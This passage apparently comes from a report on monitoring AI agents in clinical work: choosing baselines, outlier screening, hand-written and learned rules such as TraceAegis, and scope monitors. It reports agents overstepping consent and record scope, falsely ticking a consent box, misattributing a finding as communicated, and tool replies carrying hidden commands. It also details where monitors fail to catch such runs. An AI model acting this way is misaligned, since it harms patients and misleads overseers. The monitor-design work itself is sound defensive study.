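Like a protocol, the authorised task can serve as a baseline without a history or similar patients, so a monitor can use it even for the rarest patient. An agent renewing one woman's metformin has no reason to open her sister's record, however often it has done so before. But people make vague requests, such as "Please sort out her tablets", which could cover renewing a drug, stopping one or telephoning the pharmacy. Instructions from the agent's developers can be just as vague. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating agents, notes that goals such as "escalate appropriately" are only partial specifications and depend on context. An agent can also do its task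 badly without going beyond it.

The wrong metformin draft shows how much depends on the choice of baseline:

| Baseline | Fails when | Result for the wrong metformin draft |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own past | An old error has become routine | Passes if the agent has rarely opened discharge summaries |
| Clinicians' practice | Clinicians disagree or share a bad habit | Flagged if clinicians usually open them after an admission |
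| Written protocol | The patient is an exception | Passes because the kidney result meets the limit |
| Authorised task | The request is vague | Passes because the patient asked for metformin |

Protocols and the authorised task are a sensible basis for firm limits, such as a ban on controlled drugs. Breaking one of these limits should raise an alert, even if the agent has broken it many times before. Clinicians' practice is a suitable comparison for decisions that these limits leave open, and the agent's own past is suitable for detecting changes in how it acts.

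Any of these baselines has to allow for some variation. Mirto and colleagues note that an agent can take different routes from the same starting point, so a test has to specify which variations are acceptable instead of requiring one exact sequence.

### Narrow groups and too few cases

"Transplant patients" is still a broad group. Someone three months after a kidney transplant and someone ten years after a liver transplant need different care, so a fair comparison would separate them. But every division leaves fewer cases in each group. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient produce 1,024 possible groups, more than the number of patients the clinic's agent handles in a month.

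Small groups give unreliable rates. If the true rate is p and the group has n patients, the standard error of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 40%, that is about 5 percentage points with 100 patients and 15 with 10. The fall in referrals from 40% to 10% was clear among 100 transplant patients. Among 10, the same fall would mean one referral instead of the expected four, and an unchanged agent would make one referral or none in about one month in 20.

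Treating an action as abnormal because it has never happened before is also risky. Suppose no clinician has chosen a certain drug for any of the last 20 similar patients. Clinicians could still choose it for about one such patient in seven, because a drug chosen 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of not being chosen for any of 20 patients.

Patients with rare conditions are at a disadvantage however the monitor groups them. In a broad group, the right treatment for them looks improbable, so the monitor keeps flagging it, and reviewers may learn to dismiss alerts about these patients. If the group is narrow, the monitor has almost nothing to compare them with and may miss a serious error. The University of Pittsburgh's *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting*, the page of a long-running research project, describes a related fault in ordinary outlier detection. Such methods look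 for unusual entries in a dataset, so they tend to pick out patients with a rare disease or an odd combination of symptoms instead of the unusual decisions they are meant to find.

A common compromise is to let a small group borrow information from a larger one. If clinicians referred r of the n patients in the small group, and the rate in the larger group is p₀, the estimate is

(r + k·p₀) / (n + k)

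where k sets how strongly the larger group counts. Suppose clinicians referred 8 of 10 patients with a rare metabolic disease, against 10% of patients in general. With k set to 10, the expected rate for the rare disease is (8 + 1)/20, or 45%. If they had referred 80 of 100 such patients, it would be 74%, because the group's own record counts for more as it grows.

Borrowing data from another patient group is safe only if the two groups are alike, which is doubtful for agents. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, expect a language model to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict. If an agent handles a rare disease badly but other conditions well, an estimate that relies on data from those other conditions will hide the fault.

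Kellogg and colleagues instead propose pooling cases across tasks that depend on the same ability of the same model. In their invented example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write visit notes and prepare discharge instructions. Staff report missing information only occasionally in each task. Pooling the reports reveals that the model drops information when the input is too long, and the hospital can fix all three tasks by shortening the input. Pooling can reveal a general weakness in summarising when there are only a few scattered reports, but it is less useful for deciding whether a renewal was right for a patient with a rare metabolic disease.

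A monitor can also report that it has too few similar cases to judge, and pass the run to a person. This is less misleading than a score based on four patients, but people with rare conditions would wait longer for their prescriptions than everyone else. A clinic that does this should count these cases separately from its alerts, because they give no evidence of whether the agent behaved oddly.

### Predicting decisions from the patient's condition

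Conditional outlier detection is a way to compare similar patients without sorting them into fixed groups. A model learns from old records which decisions clinicians usually make for patients in a given condition. The monitor then flags decisions that the model considers improbable. The work of Hauskrecht and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh is a clear example, and it predates language-model agents. The decisions were those of clinicians looking after 4,486 heart surgery patients, and the method had five steps:

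1. It cuts each patient's record at 8 o'clock every morning. Everything up to that point is the patient's state, and the laboratory tests and drugs of the following 24 hours are the decisions. This gave 51,492 patient states.
2. It turns each state into a list of 9,282 numbers. For a blood test, these include the last value, the lowest value so far and how fast the value is changing. For a drug, they include whether the patient is taking it and how long ago it started.
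3. It trains a separate model for each decision, such as whether to give heparin, a drug that prevents clots. The models are support vector machines, a standard method for separating two classes of cases. Each model uses only the few tests, drugs or procedures that best predict its decision.
4. It scores how surprising the actual decision was. If x is the patient's state and y is the decision, the anomaly score is 1 − P(y | x). If 95% of similar patients got heparin and this one did not, the omission has a probability of 5% and a score of 0.95.
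5. It scores the same decision again using the next morning's state, and keeps the lower of the two scores. An alert follows if this exceeds a threshold.

The last step removes alerts that new information explains. Suppose leaving out heparin scored 0.95 on Monday, but on Tuesday a blood test shows a very low platelet count, which makes bleeding more likely, and the score falls to 0.30. The alert score is then 0.30, so the monitor probably raises no alert. This step delays alerts by a day. A clinician might sign an agent's metformin draft within hours, so a monitor that waited until morning could find the mistake but not stop the prescription.

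The researchers trained the models on patients from 2002 to 2004 and tested them on patients from 2005 and 2006. They first discarded 443 of the 1,149 models because their AUC for predicting what clinicians did was below 0.68. For those decisions, the recorded facts predicted clinicians' choices too poorly to define what was normal. They also left out any test, drug or procedure used in fewer than 20 patients, so the system could not assess the rarest treatments.

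Fifteen physicians, in groups of three, then reviewed 222 alerts about 100 patients. An alert counted as useful if at least two of the three reviewers thought so.

| Type of alert | Alerts reviewed | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test missing | 101 | 67 (66%) |
| Drug continued unexpectedly | 66 | 32 (48%) |
| Drug missing | 55 | 22 (40%) |
| All | 222 | 121 (55%) |

Alerts with higher anomaly scores were more often useful. Reviewers judged 66 of the 99 alerts scoring 0.8 or more to be useful, compared with about a quarter of the lowest-scoring alerts. But the score only roughly separated useful alerts from useless ones, with an AUC of 0.64.

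The false alarms show why context is hard to capture. In one case, the system recommended heparin for a patient two days after heart surgery. Most such patients get it, but this one had gone back to the operating theatre because of persistent bleeding, which was described only in free-text progress notes that the system could not read. In another case, the system recommended stopping warfarin, which like heparin prevents clots, because a test showed that the patient's blood was clotting too slowly. But the patient had a mechanical heart valve, so the result was acceptable. Other false alarms occurred when doctors chose less common but reasonable alternatives. A monitor of care agents would face all of these problems.

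A 55% share of useful alerts is high for a hospital warning system. Hauskrecht and colleagues cite studies of drug-safety alerts in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. But the comparison favours this system, because clinicians override alerts while busy with patients, whereas these reviewers judged theirs afterwards, away from the ward. The researchers also favoured high-scoring alerts when choosing which to review. Nobody reviewed the decisions the system did not flag, so the study measures something like precision but gives no estimate of sensitivity, and the system may have missed many errors.

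Disagreement among the reviewers limits what we can conclude from any such figure. Pairs of physicians agreed about an alert's usefulness 59% to 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.18 to 0.60.

A larger study produced similar results in intensive care. In *Outlier-based detection of unusual patient-management actions* (2016), Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues trained models on 16,500 patient cases and tested them on another 8,158. Eighteen clinicians assessed 240 alerts and judged between 44% and 71% of them correct, with a higher share when the system was allowed to raise fewer alerts. They again judged a larger share of laboratory alerts correct (44% to 75%) than of drug alerts (31% to 61%).

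In *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues also proposed a limit on alerts. They set the maximum alert rate for each action at α times the rate at which clinicians take it. If doctors order aspirin on 40% of patient-days and α is 0.05, the system may raise aspirin alerts on at most 2% of patient-days. For a drug that doctors order on one patient-day in 1,000, the limit is one alert per 20,000 patient-days. The rule prevents excessive alerts about rarely ordered drugs, but it gives little protection to patients who need them.

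With that setting, physicians found 52% of the alerts correct, and the researchers estimated that the system would raise 0.55 to 0.95 alerts per patient per day, or 11 to 19 a day in a unit with 20 patients. That may be manageable in intensive care, where staff watch each patient closely, but an outpatient clinic with thousands of renewals could not cope with nearly one alert per patient.

Predicting from past practice can also make unequal care look normal. The 2012 models could use patients' sex, age and race. Age often affects which treatment is right. But if doctors had ordered a test less often for patients of one race without a medical reason, a model that used race could predict fewer tests for those patients and would not flag the missing ones. Kellogg and colleagues recommend comparing every measure of a language model's performance across groups of patients. For a renewal agent,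 this means checking referral rates by race even when the model of normal care doesn't use race, because other facts, such as where a patient lives, can be correlated with it.

### Screening prescriptions

Prescriptions suit this approach well, because each one is a clear decision with a drug, a dose and a patient. In *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, Schiff, Volk and colleagues (2017) tested it on five years of records for 747,985 patients of clinics linked to two US academic medical centres. *Better medicine through machine learning* (2018) identifies the software as MedAware, a commercial product. MedAware estimates how likely a prescription is for a patient with given characteristics and flags the very unlikely ones.

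The system raised 15,693 alerts, or about one for every 48 patients. The researchers checked the charts behind 300 alerts and found that three-quarters were valid, meaning they identified a potential medication error. Three-quarters of the valid alerts were clinically useful. About 56% of the checked alerts were therefore useful, close to the 55% in the heart surgery study, though the two groups of researchers defined usefulness differently. Schiff and colleagues warn that performance depends critically on how complete and accurate the records are. If a diagnosis is missing from the record, the right drug for it will look like a mistake.

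Outlier screening also finds problems that rules miss. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, summarises a later study in which the hospitals' existing warning system would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. Chart reviewers considered 79.7% of the alerts they checked clinically valid. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports that Sheba Medical Center in Israel found that MedAware raised nearly 100 times fewer alerts than its older rule-based system, and that the alerts were five times more clinically relevant. An outlier screen could therefore find further problems in an agent's drafts even when a clinic already checks them against a protocol.

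A system that raises few alerts may still raise them late. On one hospital ward, an outlier system flagged only 0.4% of drug orders over 16 months, but 60% of its alerts came after staff had dispensed the drug. In these cases, a change in the patient's condition, for example in blood pressure or heart rate, had made a reasonable order unsafe. A monitor of renewals should also keep checking prescriptions after they are renewed, since a patient may have weeks of tablets left when a new kidney result arrives. If that result makes the drug unsafe, somebody needs to call the patient, even though the agent made no error when it drafted the renewal.

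### Finding a reason for each record that somebody opened

The methods so far judge decisions about treatment, but agents also read records constantly. Counting the records opened is a poor test too, because a busy radiologist legitimately opens far more than a family doctor does. Fabbri and LeFevre asked whether anything in the hospital's data explains an access, rather than how common the access is.

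Their method looks for a chain of facts that connects the patient to the employee who opened the record. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why Dave opened her record. If her appointment was with Dr Mike, and Dave works in Mike's department, that explains it too. An appointment with someone who has no link to Dave wouldn't explain the access. The researchers call each type of chain a template. Because administrators can't think of every good reason for opening a record, the software searches the data for templates that explain many accesses and suggests them for approval. It also uses the access log to infer which employees seem to work together, since hospitals often don't record this.

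The method explained over 94% of more than 4.5 million accesses at the University of Michigan Health System. At 94%, about 270,000 accesses would still be left for someone to consider. An access can also be explained without being justified. One of the templates explains an access by the fact that the same employee had opened the record before. This makes sense for a nurse who sees a patient every day, but it would also explain a second access by someone who had no good reason for the first. Fabbri and Lefevre later added patients' diagnoses in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (2013), so that a diagnosis of kidney disease might explain why a kidney specialist opened a record.

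Many hospitals use simpler rules that define suspicious access in advance, such as opening the record of a relative or a colleague. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) note in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* that researchers have done little to test whether such rules work.

It may be easier to find a reason for an agent's access to a record than for a staff member's, because every agent run starts with a request. If run 2041 is a metformin renewal for patient 4417, the request explains why the agent opened that patient's medication list, but not why it would open patient 4418's record or 4417's psychiatric notes. However, a template would have to allow the agent to open a discharge summary after noticing a recent admission, or the monitor would flag the careful run again.

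### Expectations that change during a task

Normal behaviour also changes as a task progresses. Daehyung Park, Charles Kemp and colleagues built a monitor for robots that feed people who have difficulty feeding themselves. It compares the robot's sensor readings with those from earlier successful feedings, and its alarm threshold varies with the robot's progress through the task. Pressure on the spoon is normal when the spoon reaches the person's mouth but worrying while the arm is still moving towards it. A single threshold for the whole movement would have to allow the pressure that is normal at the mouth, so it would miss a collision on the way.

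The context for judging a care agent's behaviour can also include the stage of the run. It is normal for a metformin renewal agent to have no kidney result after its first tool call. If it still has none when it drafts the prescription, it has skipped a check the protocol requires.

### Applying these methods to AI agents

All of these precedents concern people's decisions or an earlier kind of machine. Recent work on language models supports the general idea but has not yet produced comparable results. Kellogg and colleagues set out a monitoring framework and illustrate it with an invented case. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers and found that 105 dealt mainly with how agents behave in tests, while only 14 dealt mainly with whether an agent remains reliable over time. Their medical case study is also constructed. The 55% figure from heart surgery is therefore a reason to try conditional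 outlier detection on a renewal agent, but it cannot be used to predict how well the method would work.

Final decisions should be the easiest part to transfer. A clinic could train a model on several years of its clinicians' renewals and referrals, then use it to score the agent's. Language models might also remove one of the old method's main weaknesses, since they can read the progress notes where the bleeding patient's second operation was hidden. But if the monitor and the agent use the same model, they may misread a note in the same way, and the monitor would then approve the agent's mistake.

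The archive of clinicians' decisions will also become less useful once the agent starts work. If the clinic gives the agent the simple requests and leaves the difficult ones to its staff, clinicians' new decisions will cover only the difficult ones. A model trained on those decisions would predict too many referrals for the agent's patients and would flag the agent for renewing simple prescriptions. Adding more patient facts to the model helps only if the records contain what made the requests difficult.

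Signed drafts can also distort the baseline. When a clinician signs a renewal drafted by the agent, the health record shows a clinician's decision, but the clinician may have looked at it for only a few seconds. If the clinic retrains its monitor on these decisions every year, its baseline for clinicians' practice gradually comes to reflect the agent's own past behaviour, including its errors. The clinic can avoid this by keeping a fixed baseline from before the agent was introduced, although that will miss later changes in good practice. It can also have clinicians decide a random sample of requests without seeing the agent's draft. This takes clinicians' time, but it shows what they would do for the agent's current patients without its influence.

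## Checking the order and content of an agent's steps

Clinicians' past decisions are a poor baseline for an agent's steps, so a monitor must judge those steps by other criteria. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of monitoring methods, distinguishes criteria that people specify from criteria that software learns from earlier runs. Either kind can cover the order of the steps (did the agent read the kidney result before drafting?) and their content (was the result good enough?).

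### Rules written by hand

A hand-written rule names an event, a condition and a response. *AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing such rules, uses this form. For the metformin agent, one rule might be:

- Event: the agent tries to draft a metformin renewal.
- Condition: the run contains no kidney result, or the result is below 45 or at least twelve months old.
- Response: block the draft and refer the request to a clinician.

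Ordinary code can check this in microseconds and gives the same answer every time. The rule checker in *NOMOS* (2026) relies only on tool results and the user's messages, not on the agent's own statements, so an agent that claimed to have read the kidney result without doing so would still fail the check. Rules can also limit access by role. In *GuardAgent* (2024), an agent that queries a hospital database is allowed to show allergies to physicians and nurses, and costs to administrators.

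Rules about order have to refer to other steps in the run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) writes them in temporal logic, where G means "always" and F means "eventually". The clinic could use G(draft → F decision) to require that a clinician's decision eventually follows every draft. A monitor can find a breach of this rule only when the run ends, because until then the decision might still come. But if a rule forbids drafting before the agent has read the kidney result, the monitor can block the draft immediately.

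Elkoussy and Perez describe a triage agent that skips a required check for contraindications, which are conditions that make a treatment unsafe. Skipping the check is an error even if the agent's recommendation is correct. In their tests, which used arithmetic tools instead of medical ones, blocking a forbidden call with a warning helped five of seven models to follow procedures. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst of three settings for four of the seven, because the agent could not recover. A clinic should therefore tell a blocked agent what it missed.

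Listing every acceptable sequence instead would be impractical. Suppose an agent must read three items before it drafts and may also read up to five others, such as the allergy list or a discharge summary, in any order. Even if it never reads an item twice, there are 74,046 acceptable sequences. Rule writers therefore state what must or must not happen and allow everything else, so the rules catch only the problems somebody foresaw.

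Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, measured how much of a written policy ordinary code can enforce. For an agent that works with medical records, code could enforce 34 of 57 requirements, compared with 42 of 51 for an airline agent and 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant. Across the three agents, code could not enforce requirements about tone, unsupported statements, some set procedures and common sense. The researchers wrote code for 23 of the 34 medical requirements. One was already in place, and the other ten needed medical knowledge the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

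The 23 rules were still useful. The language model GPT-5 had the whole policy in its instructions, yet it failed the check against these rules in 23% of 300 ordinary tasks. Once the code blocked violations, the share of tasks GPT-5 completed correctly rose from 59% to 67%, probably because each error message explained what to fix.

Adding many more rules can make an agent unusable. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to turn more of the same policy into code, then replayed 300 runs that had already passed the 23 rules. The larger set blocked 167 of them, including 85 of the 86 that tried to change a record. Across all the runs they replayed, the rules triggered most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before writing to a record. Many of the blocked runs may have breached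 the policy, but the test did not measure how much useful work the agent could still do. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch protection off when policies are too strict.

A rule checker also carries out any defect in a policy exactly as written, as *NOMOS* points out. The clinic's protocol accepts the woman whose kidney function fell after her last test, so code that enforces the protocol would accept her too.

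### A test of rules in radiology

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, tested rules on simulated hospital documents. Six agents, each built on a different language model, recorded who had been told about a finding, prepared notes for cancer meetings and updated follow-up plans. The tests used 48 invented patient scenarios. For 43 of them, the researchers made a second version containing one plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that names the wrong side for a collapsed lung.

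Eleven rules checked, for example, whether a cited source existed and was current, and whether the record supported a claim that someone had been informed. In another set of runs, a language model also reviewed every entry that passed the rules.

| Safeguards | Runs with a serious error | Actions blocked | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% | None | None |
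| Permissions and rules | 16.7% | 196 | 71 (36%) |
| Permissions, rules and model checker | 13.2% | 595 | 191 (32%) |

Serious errors fell by 2.8 percentage points with the rules alone, but this could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.1 points to a rise of 0.5. With the model checker added, the total fall was 6.2 points, and its confidence interval excludes zero.

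In one run, a rule worked as intended. A scan had revealed a blood clot in a patient's lungs, and there was no record that anybody had been told. The agent tried to add a different finding, from an earlier X-ray, to the scan's summary and mark it "communicated in person". A reader could have concluded that someone had already passed on the scan's results. The rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another examination.

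But the rules mostly check where a statement comes from, not whether it is true. If the transfer letter is genuine and current, a claim that cites it can pass even though the letter names the wrong lung. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the relevant runs, whether or not they went on to make a serious error, so checking which documents they opened would not have separated good runs from bad ones. They usually treated the document as accurate, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements in these runs cited it.

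Half of the needless blocks by rules occurred because the software, by default, rejected any kind of status claim that nobody had written a rule for. Accepting such claims by default would have let unforeseen errors through. Needless blocks did not noticeably reduce the agents' success in the simulation, because the agents could revise their entries, but in a hospital each block would require another attempt or take up a person's time. A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 runs that had a justified block, for example because the agent deleted only the blocked claim and resubmitted the misleading content.

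### Learning the rules from normal runs

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, derive rules from traces of normal runs instead of writing them by hand. Their health care example is a simulated clinic triage agent. A patient describes some symptoms, and the agent calls one tool for a list of accepted symptom keywords and another for recommended departments. It then gets a visit checklist from each recommended department, out of a possible 18. TraceAegis uses the inputs, results and order of these tool calls, and doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning. It has five steps:

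1. It sorts the tools into levels. Each tool starts at the earliest position it has in any normal trace, and an algorithm then adjusts the levels until they fit all the traces. The keyword tool ends up on level 1 and the recommendation tool on level 2. Some runs open the orthopaedics checklist before the psychiatry one and others do the reverse, so the department tools share level 3.
2. It splits each run into units with one tool from each level. A run that ends with orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department, and both begin with the keyword and recommendation tools.
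3. A language model turns the units into rules. From one patient it learns that knee pain leads to orthopaedics, and from another that arm pain does. It merges these into "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".
4. It splits each new run in the same way and checks the structure. If the run contains a unit that never appeared in the normal traces, or calls tools in an order that the levels don't allow, TraceAegis flags it.
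5. If the structure is familiar, a language model checks the meaning by comparing the patient's symptoms with the rule. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails.

The researchers tested this on a benchmark with two scenarios, the clinic and a company's purchasing process, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. In half of the abnormal traces, the sequence of calls is new and malicious. For example, a user may ask the triage agent to search for sensitive files, or a tool's reply may contain a hidden command. In the other half, the sequence is familiar but the content is wrong, such as when the agent sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

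Five language models judged the traces, first on their own and then as part of TraceAegis. The table gives the clinic results. The false alarm rates are estimates derived from the published scores, which are consistent with a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces.

| Model | F1, model alone | F1, TraceAegis | False alarm rate, model alone | False alarm rate, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
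| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.666 | 0.814 | 52% | 36% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-001 | 0.670 | 0.897 | 16% | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 12% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 2% | 8% |

TraceAegis improved F1 for every model. With DeepSeek-V3, it caught 141 of the 150 malicious sequences and 148 of the 150 traces with wrong content, compared with 120 and 113 for the model alone. It did slightly worse on purchasing, where its F1 with the same model was 0.932. (The paper's introduction gives the scores for the two scenarios the wrong way round.)

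GPT-OSS-120B improved for a different reason. It caught more abnormal traces but also wrongly flagged four times as many normal ones. This change raises F1 when half the traces are abnormal, but if only 2% were, it would lower precision from about 44% to about 21%.

The researchers also removed one part of TraceAegis at a time, a test known as an ablation.

| Version | F1 with GPT-OSS-120B | F1 with DeepSeek-V3 |
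|---|---|---|
| Full TraceAegis | 0.948 | 0.965 |
| Without the rules about meaning | 0.892 | 0.908 |
| Without the levels | 0.499 | 0.756 |

Without the levels, TraceAegis derived its rules from whole runs, and one of these rules mixed up visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology. Both models did worse with these rules than with no help. The scores imply that this version wrongly flagged about half of the normal traces with DeepSeek-V3 and about three-quarters with GPT-OSS-120B.

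Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find security flaws in software. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered sequences that the company's testers had planted. They do not report how many normal runs it flagged, so its false alarm rate on this agent is unknown.

### What TraceAegis could miss in a clinic

All the clinic traces come from a simulation, and their errors are probably easier to catch than most clinical ones. Sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry is an obvious mistake, but sending one with chest pain to gastroenterology may be right or dangerous, depending on the patient. Normal clinic traces also contain 4.7 calls on average, compared with 3.4 for malicious traces and 6.6 for those with wrong content, so a monitor that only counted calls might do better than chance.

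The check on meaning accepts a referral if at least one of the patient's symptoms resembles one in the rule, even if the others do not. If a patient reports knee pain and chest pain and the agent recommends only orthopaedics, the run can pass because the knee pain fits the rule, even though the agent has ignored the chest pain. TraceAegis checks that each referral has a reason, but not that every symptom leads to a referral. Omissions matter in care, as the Pittsburgh alerts about missing laboratory tests showed.

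The same check can be too strict with unusual patients. When the language model merges rules, it is told to keep conditions that appear in most examples and drop the outliers. Jaw pain, for instance, is occasionally the main sign of a heart attack. If only a few patients in the normal traces went to cardiology because of jaw pain, the rule may leave it out, and TraceAegis could then flag a potentially life-saving referral.

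The structure check has the opposite weakness, because it never drops a relation between tools once it has learned it. If one trace in the "normal" set opens the orthopaedics checklist before the two triage steps, the published algorithm puts all three tools on the same level, and every later run in that wrong order passes the check. To correct this, somebody would have to find the faulty trace, remove it and rebuild the levels.

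The method in *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) also learns which step can follow which, but it drops most transitions it has seen only once. This removes isolated mistakes, but also steps that a single unusual patient needed. Traces alone can't show whether a rare step was a mistake or was needed. Cho and colleagues cite a proof that nobody can reliably recover the true process behind a set of runs from examples of what happened, without also having examples of what should not happen.

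They also calculate how many traces a monitor needs before it has seen every transition. If there are r transitions and each appears in at least a share p of runs, the number of traces that leaves at most a probability δ of missing any of them is

N = ln(r/δ) / p.

If there are 51 valid transitions and each appears in at least 1% of runs, collecting 693 traces gives a 95% chance of seeing them all. If the rarest appears in one run in 1,000, the same chance requires about 6,900 traces. The formula assumes that runs are independent and that the agent's normal behaviour doesn't change while the clinic collects the traces.

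Agents that work in a flexible order create a further problem. The metformin agent can read the medication list, the kidney result and the protocol in any order, so TraceAegis would put all three tools on one level and the draft on the next. It would split a run into three pairs: medication list and draft, kidney result and draft, protocol and draft. If the agent skips the kidney result, the other two pairs still match earlier runs, so the run passes the structure check. If the agent also opens a discharge summary for the first time, the pair of discharge summary and draft is new, so TraceAegis flags the run. The hand-written rule about kidney results would correctly flag the first run and pass the second, so a clinic should keep such rules even if it also learns from traces.

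*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that TraceAegis, which learns from traces, needs labelled templates for each scenario. A clinic that uses agents for renewals, bookings and referrals would have to prepare a separate set for each task.

### Finding the faulty step

TraceAegis learns only from normal runs. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model on both normal and faulty runs, so that it can identify the first step that went wrong. A reviewer can then go straight to that step, and software can return the agent to the point just before it. Returning the agent to that point would work for a draft that is still in the queue, but it can't undo a telephone call to a patient.

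Few real traces come with a label for the faulty step, so the researchers made their own labelled traces. They changed one step in a good run and had a strong language model write the rest of the run from that point. Because they had chosen the step, they knew where the fault was. They produced 63,484 runs, half normal and half faulty. The faults were failed tasks, needless steps, and carrying on when a task was impossible or already finished.

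The trained model, TrajAD, is small, with four billion parameters. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for normal and faulty runs, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% before training. It was much worse at locating faults than at detecting them. It identified the exact step and gave a matching description of the error 53.75% of the time, compared with 5.5% before training.

The researchers also trained a version of TrajAD without examples from one field, simulated physical tasks, and tested it on that field. It detected faults about as well as a version trained on such tasks, but located only 38.25% of them, compared with 52.5%. None of the tasks, which also covered reasoning, mathematics, programming and web navigation, involved health care, so a clinic that used TrajAD without further training might learn that something was wrong but not where. Some of the labels would also need to change,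 because TrajAD learns to treat repeated steps as faults, and an agent that rereads a kidney result just before drafting may be sensibly checking for an update.

Detectors in this field often score highly on synthetic traces. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), a smaller detector that takes 32 milliseconds per check, has an F1 of 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic benchmarks. But *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* describes another detector, developed with 35,000 synthetic traces, that flagged 66.7% of normal data. A clinic should therefore test any detector on its own normal traces before relying on it.

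### Predicting a violation before it happens

Several harmless steps can add up to a harmful run. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file, write a summary and send an email, but it leaks data if the email contains the confidential details. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a way to estimate the chance of a harmful outcome like this while the agent is still working.

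After each step, SafetyDrift records the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules convert these facts into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. A run that reaches "violated" stays there, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone. SafetyDrift then treats the run as a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next level depends only on the current one.

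The researchers estimated these probabilities from 285 simulated runs. An agent at the mild level has a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 13% chance of a violation. From elevated, the chance of a violation at the next step is 7%. The probability that an agent at the mild level commits a violation within two steps is therefore

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24.

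Within five steps it is about 46%. SafetyDrift uses separate probabilities for each type of task and raises an alert when the predicted risk passes a threshold. On 72 test runs, it detected 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%). On average, its warnings came 3.7 steps before the violation. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of the violations and had a false alarm rate of 38.2%.

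Much of this success may come from knowing the type of task. Violations occurred in all 100 of the study's communication runs and 80 of its 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of its 157 technical runs. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling run, without checking any steps, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), about the same as SafetyDrift. Knowing the type of task would not help in a clinic whose agent handles only renewals, because every run would be the same type.

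Dhodapkar and Pishori suggest a lower threshold for a medical agent than for a coding assistant, which would catch more violations but also flag more safe runs. They tested SafetyDrift only in simulated environments, so, like TrajAD, it has no results from live care. Its definition of a violation would also need to change, because SafetyDrift classifies most steps by the tool and file involved and doesn't check what the agent sends. If an agent reads sensitive data and then emails someone outside the organisation, the run counts as a violation even if the agent removed every confidential detail first. An agent that correctly sends a discharge summary to a patient's own doctor would break the same rule.

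## Checking whether a run still serves the authorised task

An agent that sends a discharge summary to a patient's doctor breaches privacy unless somebody asked it to send the summary. The tool call is the same either way, so rules about which tools an agent uses, and in what order, can't always catch the breach. An agent can therefore leave its task through a series of steps that each look proper.

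*BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on patients' behalf, includes an example of an agent arranging a mobility device. At step 26 the agent asked for permission to contact the patient's primary care office, and the patient agreed. At step 34 it ticked a box stating that the patient had reviewed when the permission would end and how to withdraw it, although the agent had never raised either point. At step 65 it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic the patient's date of birth and member number. Booking an evaluation is normal work for such an agent, but this booking was wrong because the permission from step 26 covered only the primary care office.

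Agents can also search more of a patient's records than the task allows. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025) describes database agents that searched all of a patient's admissions when their instructions limited them to the current hospital stay. A correct final answer doesn't rule out such errors. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) evaluated 16 agentic systems on 750 patient cases and found that up to one in five correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case authors had explicitly prohibited.

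He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, present a monitor for this problem. They call it RGE, after the three things it tracks:

- Role: does the agent stay within the scope it was given?
- Goal: is it still pursuing what the user asked for?
- Evidence: do its actions rest on the request, on information from the user or on something it has observed?

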